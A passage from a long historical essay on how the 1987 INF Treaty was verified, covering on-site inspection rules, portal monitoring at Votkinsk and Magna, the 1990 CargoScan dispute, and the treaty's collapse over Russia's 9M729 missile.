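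Engineers at American weapons laboratories were looking for ways to do the second. One idea was to fit each permitted missile with a microchip that inspectors could query. Another was to record the surface pattern of a small patch of each missile as a kind of fingerprint. John Adam described these schemes in the Washington Post in January 1988, in another clipping from the CIA file, and quoted a senior official as saying that no practical one had yet emerged.

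Under the ban, from June 1991, a photograph of one SS-20 would be evidence of a breach, unless it was one of the 15 missiles that each side could keep on display. Under a ceiling, the same photograph would have shown only that the Soviet Union had some SS-20s, which everyone already knew. Larger violations of the ban were also easier to detect. If the United States had only a one-in-five chance of spotting any particular hidden missile, it would have had about a 67 per cent chance of spotting at least one of five hidden in separate places, and about an 89 per cent chance with ten. Hiding them all in one shed would have lowered those odds, but inspectors or an informant could then have found them all by finding that shed.

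To maintain a permitted force of 33 SS-20s, the Soviet Union would also have needed trained crews, garages, repair shops and spares, and it would have wanted to test-fire a missile occasionally. The same people, facilities and tests could have supported a few extra missiles. Once the treaty had banned production, test flights and the bases themselves, any sign of them was suspicious.

Shultz said publicly that the INF Treaty would be easier to verify than limits on strategic arms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification*. Japan and China had already privately urged the Soviets to accept zero missiles everywhere, Rowny recalls in his interviews for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. Both governments argued that the Senate would make trouble over verifying any other number, and did not dwell on their own wish to be free of the SS-20s in Asia.

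### What the treaty left alone

The treaty did not require either side to destroy any nuclear warheads. Before a missile reached the destruction site, its owner could remove the nuclear device and guidance system and reuse both. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the treaty's leading opponent, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a missile was only a carrying case and that the treaty spared the part that killed people. Carlucci, by then defence secretary, had to bring models to a hearing to show what the two sides would scrap.

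He gave several reasons for leaving warheads out. Destroying the uranium and plutonium inside them was close to impossible. The United States also wanted to keep its material because the Soviet Union could produce more far more easily. And Soviet engineers could not mount an SS-20's warhead on another missile without some redesign and testing. Helms was right that the treaty left warheads out, but stored warheads could not have threatened Europe, and the missiles that carried them were much easier to count and to destroy in front of witnesses.

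The treaty also allowed cruise missiles launched from ships and aircraft, although some could reach the same targets. Moscow had at first wanted the INF talks to cover nuclear-capable aircraft, but by 1987 the talks covered only missiles on land, and the two governments left those on ships and aircraft to the strategic arms talks. Nitze said in December 1987 that the two sides had yet to agree on how many sea-launched cruise missiles to allow or how to verify the limit. Adding them to the INF Treaty would have brought the unresolved argument from the Reykjavik overnight session into an otherwise nearly finished agreement. Leaving them out meant that the same kind of missile could be legal at sea and illegal on land. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) notes that Washington later complained to Moscow about a Russian missile once it was clear that the missile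 was ground-launched.

The treaty also did not cover missiles belonging to allies. West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria destroyed theirs between 1991 and 2002 by their own decisions. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the treaty's checks did not apply to this destruction.

### How much cheating was too much

The administration did not claim that it could find every hidden missile. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that Nitze told the Senate no system of checks could rule out a few hidden missiles somewhere in the "great expanses of the Soviet Union". According to Gottemoeller, Shultz also testified that complete certainty was impossible.

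The treaty's defenders judged it by a standard they called "effective verification", which required the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant breach early enough to respond. Nitze explained how the treaty met this standard in a speech a week after the signing. He argued that if the Soviet Union secretly kept some SS-20s, it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing. The hidden missiles would become less reliable every year, and Soviet commanders would know it.

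This argument was weaker for 1988 than for 1998, because a missile hidden in the first year would have been as reliable as ever and its crew would still have remembered how to fire it. But the Soviet Union was still destroying its declared SS-20s during the first three years, so a hidden stock would at first have added little to the missiles it openly held.

Critics doubted that the United States knew how many missiles to look for, an objection Reason's *Trust But Verify* made during the ratification debate. American intelligence estimates gave it some support. The New York City Tribune reported that the CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600 SS-20s in 1987, then raised the figure to 700 after the Soviet Union declared about 650. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Carlucci asked the agency's director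 to lower his estimate, and the director refused because he had no new evidence.

The gap came mainly from the Pentagon's long-held assumption that each launcher had at least one spare missile for a second shot. The Pentagon therefore estimated that there were 800 to 900 SS-20s with the field units and another 200 to 300 in storage. Nobody had photographed the extra missiles. The treaty could not settle the question directly, because inspectors could count the missiles at listed sites but had no right to search elsewhere.

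For years Washington had wanted short-notice inspections "anytime, anywhere", until American intelligence and military officials pointed out that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. Gordon reports that the White House briefly revived the idea in November 1987, in what officials called the "Froot Loops plan". Each side would keep a secret list of places closed to inspection, so the United States could let Soviet inspectors visit a breakfast cereal factory but refuse them access to a highly sensitive site. Vorontsov abruptly dismissed the plan, and the negotiators settled for inspections at declared sites. The administration said it could accept less because a ban was easier to verify than a limit.

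Helms put the number of hidden SS-20s at up to 300, which would have carried up to 900 warheads. Defenders of the treaty could reply that the Soviet Union would still have thousands of strategic warheads and could aim some of them at Europe, though Nitze called that a waste of expensive missiles. But if 900 extra warheads would have made little difference to the military balance, destroying the declared SS-20s made less difference than the treaty's supporters sometimes suggested. The stronger case for the treaty was political. It removed a missile that had made Europeans doubt the American guarantee, and hidden SS-20s could not frighten people who did not know about them.

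The other half of the standard, responding in time, was harder to defend. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that finding a violation did not mean anyone would act on it. American intelligence had found the Krasnoyarsk radar, and officials in Washington were still arguing about how to respond. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's former military commander, wanted the treaty to address withdrawal if the Soviets cheated. The text allowed a country to withdraw on six months' notice, but only if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty prescribed no lesser penalty for a smaller breach, and left complaints to a joint body, the Special Verification Commission.

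Some senators also wanted to delay destroying the missiles until the Soviet bloc had cut its larger conventional armies. Nitze answered that this could take years, during which the SS-20s would stay in place. Most of the Senate agreed with him, and election-year politics helped because both parties wanted the treaty, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). The Senate approved it 93 to 5 on 27 May 1988, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents in Moscow on 1 June, and thirty days later each side could send its first inspectors.

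## How the on-site inspections worked

The first American inspectors landed in Moscow on 1 July 1988, the earliest day the treaty allowed. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on whether there should be three or seven inspections a year. The INF Treaty gave the two governments the right to more than 340 in its first full year, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the American inspection agency's official history.

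In the spring of 1987 the United States proposed much broader inspections, almost anywhere, but it dropped the idea by the end of the summer.

### "Any time and place"

American negotiators presented their verification proposals in March 1987, about a week after the draft treaty. A State Department spokesman said they included "inspection and a permanent presence" at key installations, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*. The National Security Archive calls this the "any time and place" proposal and reports that Soviet acceptance surprised the Americans. When Shultz raised verification in Moscow on 14 April, Gorbachev offered him a more thorough system than Washington was prepared for.

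Some hard-liners in Washington had liked the proposal because they expected it to make Moscow reject the treaty. Time reported at the end of that summer that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected once Moscow seemed likely to agree. One Pentagon official told the magazine that the thought of Soviet visitors touring an American company's missile plant "drove our people up the wall". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*, one version of the plan would have allowed visits to suspected factories at two hours' notice and stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country.

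On 24 August the United States reduced its inspection demands. According to the Heritage Foundation, it no longer wanted permanent inspectors at plants that made, assembled, repaired or stored the missiles, and it would accept short-notice visits to a handful of sites chosen in advance, none of them in Europe.

The administration's explanation was that Gorbachev had just agreed to eliminate all the missiles, so there would be no factories or launch sites left to inspect. This was a reasonable argument against counting missiles at factory gates but a poor one against visiting suspicious places, because under a ban the main worry is a missile hidden at an unlisted site. It also does not explain the objections from the FBI and the CIA, which were about Soviet visitors in the United States.

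The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December was stricter than the American position in August. It opened nearly every listed site, including those in Europe, to short-notice visits and stationed inspectors permanently outside one factory in each country. But inspectors could not visit unlisted sites.

Washington drew back first, largely to protect its own sites. It is less clear whether Moscow would have opened every site in the Soviet Union. According to the Reagan Library, Reagan complained in a statement of 14 September that the Soviets had agreed in principle to many of the checks but had not supplied some key details. Vorontsov rejected the "Froot Loops plan" in November, but that does not settle the question either, because the plan let each side keep a secret list of closed places.

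### An agency to inspect and to be inspected

Neither country had an organisation that could do this work. The nearest precedent was an agreement that 35 countries reached in Stockholm in 1986, which let four-person teams watch large military exercises. In 1987 those countries carried out five such inspections between them.

In January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency, which would inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors around American ones. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had been an army attaché in Moscow. According to Harahan, about 40 officers and sergeants started work in February in temporary offices in Washington, while planners estimated that the job would take up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The FBI had objected to Soviet visitors but helped to supervise them, as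 its director chose the agency's deputy in charge of counterintelligence.

Lajoie told his teams to be polite but firm. He described the work as a limited, specific job under a single treaty, and did not want them to treat it as a clash between two world systems.

### Four kinds of visit and a permanent post

The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | When | Notice before landing | Team | What the inspectors checked |
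|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | 16 hours | Up to 10 | The numbers each side had declared |
| Elimination | Whenever a side destroyed missiles | 72 hours | Up to 20 | That crews followed the agreed procedure |
| Closeout | After a side closed a site | 16 hours | Up to 10 | That nothing banned remained |
| Short-notice | For 13 years | 16 hours | Up to 10 | Any listed site except missile factories |
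| Portal monitoring | Continuously, for up to 13 years | None | Up to 30 | What left one factory |

The baseline inspections checked the lists of missiles and sites that the two governments had exchanged. The Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections* describes the team that landed on 1 July. Sixteen hours earlier, Washington had sent Moscow the inspectors' names, their arrival time and the hour when their leader would name the site they wanted to see, but not the site itself. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the leader had to name the site between four and 48 hours after landing. The Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the team there.

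At the site, an escort told the inspectors how many missiles and launchers it held and gave them a diagram showing where they were. After a briefing of no more than an hour, the team had 24 hours to look around. Inspectors could stand at the exits, walk the perimeter and search any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Then they had four hours to write a report, which the team leader and an escort signed. Each government kept a copy, and the inspected side could add its own comments.

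In the first 60 days, American teams made 114 baseline inspections covering 129 sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 sites. One American team, under Commander John Williams, measured all six types of Soviet missile, and later teams used its measurements to recognise them.

Elimination inspectors knew in advance where they were going. They compared the missiles at the destruction site with the list the host had sent, watched the crews burn, crush or cut them up, and could point out any departure from the procedure. In May 1991, at Kapustin Yar, Williams, by then a captain, and his Soviet counterpart signed the report on the elimination of the last of the Soviet Union's 654 SS-20s.

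Before closing a missile base, a side had to move the missiles to a destruction site and give 30 days' notice of the move, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Routine Closeout Inspections*. Inspectors came once the base was empty. In December 1988 Lajoie joined a team that had just checked a former cruise missile site at Jelgava, in Latvia. When a local reporter asked whether he would be back, he said probably, but not often, since "the missiles are all destroyed and the bases are empty".

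Short-notice inspections let each side go back to such places for years afterwards. They followed the same timetable as the baseline visits, and the host learned which site the team had chosen at most nine hours before the team arrived. Each country used its full quota of 60 inspections in the first three years.

### What were the odds of a visit?

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total. The listed sites numbered about 130 on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side. If each side picked sites at random and never visited the same one twice in a year, a site's chance of being inspected that year was the number of inspections divided by the number of listed sites on its side.

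| Treaty years | Visits a year | Chance for a given Soviet site | Chance for a given American site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20 | 15% | 65% |
| 4 to 8 | 15 | 12% | 48% |
| 9 to 13 | 10 | 8% | 32% |

If the Americans chose 20 of the 130 Soviet sites at random each year, the chance that they visited a given site at least once in the first three years was 1 − (110/130)³, or about 39 per cent. If they had avoided repeating sites, it would have been 60 out of 130, or 46 per cent. For an American site, random choice each year gives 96 per cent over three years. Published counts of the sites differ by a few, and the treaty exempted the missile factories, but neither changes these figures much.

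Equal quotas let Moscow inspect a much larger share of American sites than Washington could inspect of Soviet ones. A Soviet base commander could reasonably expect to go three years without a short-notice visit, though Americans still came for the baseline and closeout inspections.

For a government that wanted to cheat, the chance that inspectors would miss all its hiding places mattered more than the chance that they would visit any one base. If it had hidden missiles at five listed sites, inspectors would have had a 57 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them within a year, and about a 92 per cent chance within three. These figures assume that inspectors would find any missiles at the sites they visited, and that the government would hide missiles at sites it had declared to the other side, which would have been foolish.

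The short-notice inspections were most useful for keeping a cheating country from using the garages and workshops at the listed sites. A secret missile force would have needed garages and workshops elsewhere, which American satellites might have detected.

At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* gave the inspectors even less credit. It argued that the real deterrent to cheating was the lack of any reason to do it, because the Soviet Union could legally build more long-range missiles to cover the same targets. That was probably the main reason to expect compliance, but it would not have reassured American senators who distrusted Moscow's motives, and the treaty needed their votes.

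### What inspectors could not see

Many listed sites also held weapons that the treaty did not limit. *High stakes in INF verification*, an article written during the negotiations, warned that badly drafted rules could compromise industrial security and produce endless disputes. The negotiators addressed these risks mainly with a rule about size.

Inspectors could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was large enough to hold a banned item. If it was too small, they could only measure the outside. They did not open a container that was the right size for one missile if the host said it held one, because the host had already declared the contents. If the host said a large container held no banned missile, they could weigh it or look inside. Canisters for permitted missiles stayed shut, except in special cases.

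The rules were tighter at bases that had closed, because the host might have moved other weapons in. There the host's own staff took the measurements at the inspectors' request. If the team saw a large object under a cover, the host had to prove that it was not a banned missile, but could choose how, for example by lifting part of the cover or by weighing or measuring the object.

The inspectors carried very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* lists tape measures, portable scales, torches, compasses, tamper-proof seals and two Polaroid cameras. The hosts examined everything on arrival, and both sides had to be present to open the store where the equipment stayed between visits. Inspectors could not take photographs, but an escort would take them on request with the inspectors' camera and give each side a print.

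Escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout and decided how they travelled. Each government could strike a name from the other's list of inspectors. Inspectors could not disclose what they had learned without their own government's permission, even after leaving the job.

The only advanced instruments that travelling teams used were radiation detectors, and they used them only to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. The Soviet Union was converting some of its SS-20 bases for the SS-25, a permitted missile with a range of 10,500 kilometres. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, but the SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons, which pass through the canister wall.

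In the summer of 1989 Williams led a special team that measured both missiles in their canisters to provide a standard for comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how later teams used it. A missile passed if its reading came within 50 per cent of the standard; otherwise the host had to open the canister. The team could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, regardless of the readings. In most cases the inspectors learned how many warheads a missile carried without seeing the missile, and inspectors at AI data centres would need similarly narrow answers.

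### Votkinsk and the twenty-centimetre difference

The SS-20 and SS-25 caused a bigger problem at the factory in Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. Workers there had assembled the SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23, all of which the treaty banned, and were still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two sides could not close the plant, so trains would go on carrying missiles out of it.

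The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains why the cargo was hard to identify. The first stage of an SS-25 closely resembled that of an SS-20. The canisters were similar in size and weight, and so were the railway wagons. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was longer, at 3.07 metres rather than 2.87. The Americans feared that the Soviet Union might put an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister and send it out through the gate as a permitted missile.

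Washington had given up permanent inspectors in August, but the treaty restored them. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter. In Geneva, Soviet negotiators proposed letting the Americans at the Votkinsk plant use approved sensors and imaging equipment to measure a missile inside its canister. If the Soviet Union stopped assembling missiles that resembled the SS-20 for twelve months, at any time after the second year, both sides would lose the right to station inspectors at the plants.

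Some senators still thought the treaty's wording left Moscow free to make a key part of the SS-20. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the negotiators had to return to Geneva for a marathon session with "puzzled but intensely irritated" Soviets to settle the point. The result won over Senator Sam Nunn.

Colonel Douglas Englund and his team began work at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. Soviet officials had to tell the inspectors whenever a shipment was big and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage. Such shipments had to leave by one gate, and the plant could have only two other exits, both with sensors. The inspectors measured the wagon, and if it was large enough and the Soviets said it held a missile, they could X-ray it. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look in, but the missile stayed inside.

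Inspectors could open eight canisters a year, so they would have caught a single disguised SS-20 only by luck, though the plant could not know which canisters they would choose. The X-ray machine was meant to check every missile that left the plant, so the American government did not consider its monitoring complete without the machine.

The Soviets closely restricted the inspectors' movements. At first the inspectors stayed in a hotel 15 kilometres away, and Soviet escorts took them to the plant by bus for each shift. In January 1989, ten American cargo flights brought furniture and equipment to the nearest large city, and by that spring Soviet builders had put up three dormitories and an office building on a compound of about one hectare next to the plant. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, called living there "the adventure of all adventures", but wrote that the Americans had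 to ask a day in advance to leave the compound and that the Soviets often refused. Escorts always accompanied them when they went out.

Most of the American inspectors were civilians. To keep the new agency small, the government hired the Hughes Technical Services Company to run the equipment, and Hughes supplied up to 23 of the 30 people on site, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks.

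### The factory in Utah

The United States no longer assembled anything that looked like a banned missile, so Soviet inspectors had no comparable plant to monitor. The treaty gave them one anyway, so that both countries would have the same burden. It required the two sides to agree on a factory that had once made parts for INF missiles, and they chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, near Salt Lake City, where a private company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until June 1987.

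Hercules was still making other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company and the inspection agency put up a double fence nearly three metres high around the 75-hectare site and built a single road for any vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing II's first stage. All employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and security. Lajoie thanked the company for its cooperation "after a difficult start", and promised that American escorts would ensure that the visitors did "what they have to, but no more".

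Colonel Anatoly Samarin and 21 other Soviet inspectors arrived on 2 July but waited until the 5th to start work, out of respect for the American holiday. They used a tape measure and a rod to check whether cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. The two governments later lowered the length to 3.25 metres, so more cargo came under inspection. The Soviets had the same right as the Americans to install an X-ray machine but never did. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the Soviets had four television cameras at Magna, while the Americans had 28 at Votkinsk.

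The Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, could learn little about compliance because the plant had already stopped making Pershing motors. Their presence was more useful for bargaining. Almost every right in the treaty applied to both sides, so a restriction on the Americans at Votkinsk could lead to one on the Soviets at Magna, and vice versa. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often asked Englund and his alternate, Colonel George Connell, how the Americans were treating the inspectors at Magna. When the two men returned to Washington, they often flew on to Utah to find out.

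The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* records that Vladimir Sadovnikov, the head of the Votkinsk plant, visited Magna in February 1988. He thus saw what the treaty would require of an American company months before the first American inspectors started work at his plant's gate.

The rule applied to living quarters too, though it did not require them to be equally comfortable. The United States built apartments for the Soviet inspectors, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, at a planned cost of $1.6 million. The Soviet Union had to pay for them, because the treaty made each side pay to house its own resident inspectors. The Soviets moved in on 18 April 1989, about two weeks after the Americans moved into their dormitories at Votkinsk.

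### CargoScan and the commission in Geneva

A travelling inspector who saw something odd first asked the escort to explain it. If the answer did not satisfy him, he could ask for a photograph and put the question in his report. Officials in the two capitals then decided whether to take the question to the Special Verification Commission, which first met in Geneva in June 1988.

The two sides were equal on the commission, which had no independent chairman, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed. It could also improve the inspection rules without formally amending the treaty. It spent much of its first eighteen months on problems that the inspectors had reported from Votkinsk and Magna. This work led to a long memorandum of agreement on 21 December 1989, which covered almost every detail of life at the gates, from measuring methods to how the inspectors could visit their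 embassies. It also set out how the Americans should install and use the CargoScan X-ray machine.

The machine was still not working almost eighteen months after the inspectors had arrived. It was designed to pull each wagon by cable through a building and past an X-ray source, so that inspectors could measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Much of the delay was practical. The Americans had to ship the equipment to the Urals and test it, while Soviet engineers laid the foundations, built a railway spur and put up a shielding wall. Soviet officials also had to approve the technical documents and operating procedures. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready.

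In late February the Soviets raised new objections about the safety of the X-rays, the joint procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered that the treaty and the December memorandum had already authorised the system. The question about the tapes was reasonable, since stored X-ray images of the SS-25 would have been valuable to Americans studying a missile aimed at the United States, but the Soviets had had two months since the memorandum to raise it.

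On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile came out of the plant. Peterson asked to scan it and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to leave it in a shelter on the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments talked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when the plant's officials announced that they were taking it out and that more wagons would follow without a scan.

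Peterson protested that the Soviets were denying the United States its rights. He had photographs taken and asked them to open the canister, as the treaty allowed, and they did. Two more wagons left that day after inspectors checked them by hand. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode the "Votkinsk missile crisis".

The Soviet side broke the rules on scanning but followed the rule on opening canisters, so the Americans could at least confirm that the missile they had been guarding was not an SS-20. They could not confirm this for the other two missiles, whose second stages they could not measure from outside.

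The American secretary of state, James Baker, complained formally to Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, with the American group led by the defence secretary's representative on the Geneva commission. The experts spent five days going over the machine and its procedures with the people who ran the site, and agreed on changes that met the Soviet objections but still let the scanner work. By the end of March 1990, about twenty months after Englund's team started work, the Americans were X-raying the missiles that left the plant.

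## How the treaty held and how it ended

The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk ran without another serious dispute until the treaty's inspections ended in 2001, almost ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Twelve successors

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, seven months after it destroyed its last SS-20. Its old missile bases were now in several countries, and the Americans could keep inspecting them only if those countries accepted the treaty. According to the State Department, Washington therefore treated twelve former Soviet republics as successors. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that the three Baltic states stayed outside the treaty, although several of the old sites, including Jelgava, were on their territory.

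Six of the twelve successor states had sites open to inspection. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, agreed not to take part in inspections or meetings of the Special Verification Commission. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine continued to take part and divided the visits to American sites among themselves. In November 1994 these four countries and the United States signed a formal agreement to continue. The arrangement probably held because it required so little of the new governments. The existing missiles were already gone, so they only had to admit a few inspectors and not build new missiles.

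In 1990 the United States discovered that Moscow had given SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements*. Moscow had transferred them before signing the treaty, and the three recipients had never joined it, so no one had violated it. The 1988 baseline inspections could not have revealed these missiles because they covered only what the two superpowers declared as their own. Washington spent the next decade persuading the countries that held them to scrap them, and helped Slovakia pay to do so.

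### After the inspectors left

Inspection rights ended at midnight on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. The ban had no end date, and the parties still had to send each other notices and not interfere with each other's satellites. In the last six months of inspections, American teams made five short-notice visits and found nothing unusual. They also confirmed that no SS-20 had left Votkinsk.

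The loss of inspections seemed small at the time. Since 1991 the short-notice teams had mostly been checking that closed bases were still closed. In Germany, eleven of the twelve former sites were in civilian use. American monitors stayed at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant under START, the treaty on strategic arms. The State Department reported no compliance problems for 2001, though Russia had complaints about some American missiles and a test silo. The commission met in October 2003 and then not again for thirteen years.

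Russia's interest in the treaty faded soon after the inspections ended. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, the agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev had disagreed over at Reykjavik. Soon after that withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia hinted that it might leave the INF Treaty, according to *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017). In October 2004, according to the U.S. State Department (2019), the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, that Moscow wanted to get out. Ivanov publicly called the treaty "a Cold War relic" in 2006, and the next year he suggested that both countries withdraw together, but Washington declined.

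Russia's stated complaint was that other countries could build missiles it could not. The treaty had never bound China, North Korea, Iran or Pakistan, and all four had missiles in the banned range or were working on them. In 2007 Russia and the United States jointly called on every country to give up such missiles. Russia followed with a written proposal in 2008, and France made one too, but neither led to an agreement. Moscow and Washington had little to offer China in return, because each had already scrapped its own missiles under the treaty in exchange for the other doing the same.

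### The 9M729

According to the State Department, the Russian design bureau Novator was secretly developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the middle of that decade. It looked much like two lawful Russian missiles, the shorter-range, truck-launched 9M728 and the ship-launched Kalibr.

In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, described how Russia had tested the missile in two sets of flights from the Kapustin Yar range. His office published the account as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. In the first set, the missile flew well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such flights for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, because a country has to test those somewhere. In the second set, the missile flew less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which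 was also lawful if the missile could go no farther.

Either set could therefore pass as legal. Russia broke the treaty by using the same missile for both, which made it a ground-launched missile with a banned range. The exception Russia used as cover existed because the 1987 negotiators had left sea-launched missiles out of the treaty.

The United States was slow to accuse Russia of violating the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, press reports put the first American suspicions in 2008, and officials began telling members of Congress in late 2011. The United States raised the matter with Russia in May 2013. Yet its public compliance report for that year listed no INF concerns, as the Arms Control Association's *No Evidence of INF Treaty Violation in 2013 Compliance Report* pointed out, and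 a Pentagon missile survey in July 2013 stated that neither country had missiles banned by the treaty. The United States formally accused Russia in July 2014. It may have taken this long partly because it had to link two sets of flights, each of which looked innocent on its own.

For years Russian officials said they did not know which missile the Americans meant. The United States gave them the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but did not publish the missile's Russian name until late 2017. Russia then acknowledged the 9M729 and said it was an improved version of a permitted missile. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had covered less than 480 kilometres.

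That figure could not settle the question. Under the treaty, a missile's range was the distance it could fly on all its fuel, and one flight of 480 kilometres does not show how much fuel was left or whether the missile had flown farther before. Russia never answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. But the American evidence was also hard for outsiders to judge, because officials kept much of it secret to protect their sources. NATO gradually moved towards the American view, calling a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment" in July 2018 and fully supporting the American decision to leave by February 2019.

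### The charges against the United States

Russia answered with three accusations of its own, and Ryan, a retired American general, examined each.

Russia's weakest complaint concerned armed drones, which it said met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile as an unmanned vehicle that flies on wings. Ryan replied that the treaty banned missiles, and that a drone comes back to fly again. The second concerned the rockets that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests. The treaty let each side use existing types of rocket stage for this, but the Americans had developed new ones, and Ryan thought the government should review whether this was allowed.

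Ryan took the third charge most seriously. The American missile defence site in Romania used the Mk-41, a launcher that on ships can fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty banned land-based missiles of the Tomahawk's range. The United States said that the land version of the launcher lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. Ryan answered that the treaty banned launchers and support equipment separately, so missing equipment did not make the launcher legal. He suggested altering the launchers in Romania visibly and permanently. In his view, Russia had tested and deployed a banned missile, while the United States had an untested ability that it had not intended to create.

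### Why the commission failed

The Special Verification Commission met twice on the dispute, in November 2016 and December 2017. The first session came three years after the United States first complained, though experts from the two countries had already met separately. At the second, the participants agreed that the treaty was important, and Russia again denied breaking it.

In March 1990 members of the same commission helped end the quarrel over the Votkinsk scanner within weeks. Both governments wanted the treaty to work at the time, and the argument was about procedures that engineers could change. In 2017 Russia denied the facts, and the commission had no chairman who could rule on them.

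In January 2019, Russia made a last offer to display the 9M729 and show that the missile could not fly a banned distance, if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official who led their delegation, said that looking at the missile would not tell the Americans how far it could fly. Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign officers and reporters anyway, but American officials did not attend.

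Thompson was right about a missile on display, but the two countries had solved a similar problem in 1989, when they agreed how to tell a canister holding an SS-20 from one holding an SS-25. With some effort they might have agreed on a way to check the fuel load and engine of the 9M729. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* makes the broader point that after 2014 they had no jointly gathered data to consult. Because Washington refused, they also didn't jointly check the Russian complaint about Romania, the strongest of the three.

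### What ended it

President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. His administration suspended American obligations and gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August.

The end of inspections does not clearly explain the Russian programme, although the programme began within a few years of it. Short-notice inspectors had never been allowed into missile factories or unlisted sites. They might have made it riskier to hide the 9M729 at an old base, but they could not have measured its range, and American intelligence detected the programme without them.

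New technology had also weakened the treaty, as Ryan argues, because drones and sea-launched missiles could now do much of what the treaty prevented on land. But this should have given Russia less reason to violate it. President Vladimir Putin complained in 2017 that the treaty had amounted to unilateral Soviet disarmament, because the United States had missiles on ships and aircraft and Moscow did not. He added that Russia now had them too. If so, the ban constrained Russia less than before. Coats's explanation for the violation was that land-based missiles are relatively cheap and hard to destroy, and leave the sea-launched ones for other uses.

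China's absence from the treaty gave Trump a reason not to regret its loss, but mattered less to the legal case for withdrawal. The formal American declarations of December 2018 and February 2019 relied on the Russian breach. As late as December 2017, a senior State Department official was calling the treaty a pillar of international security.

The loss of political interest explains most of the INF Treaty's collapse. By the American account of a private meeting in 2004, Ivanov asked to leave the treaty, four years before the first reported American suspicions of a Russian violation. His public remarks support that account. A treaty can survive a serious breach if the governments in it still want it, as the ABM Treaty did for thirteen years after Moscow admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke it.

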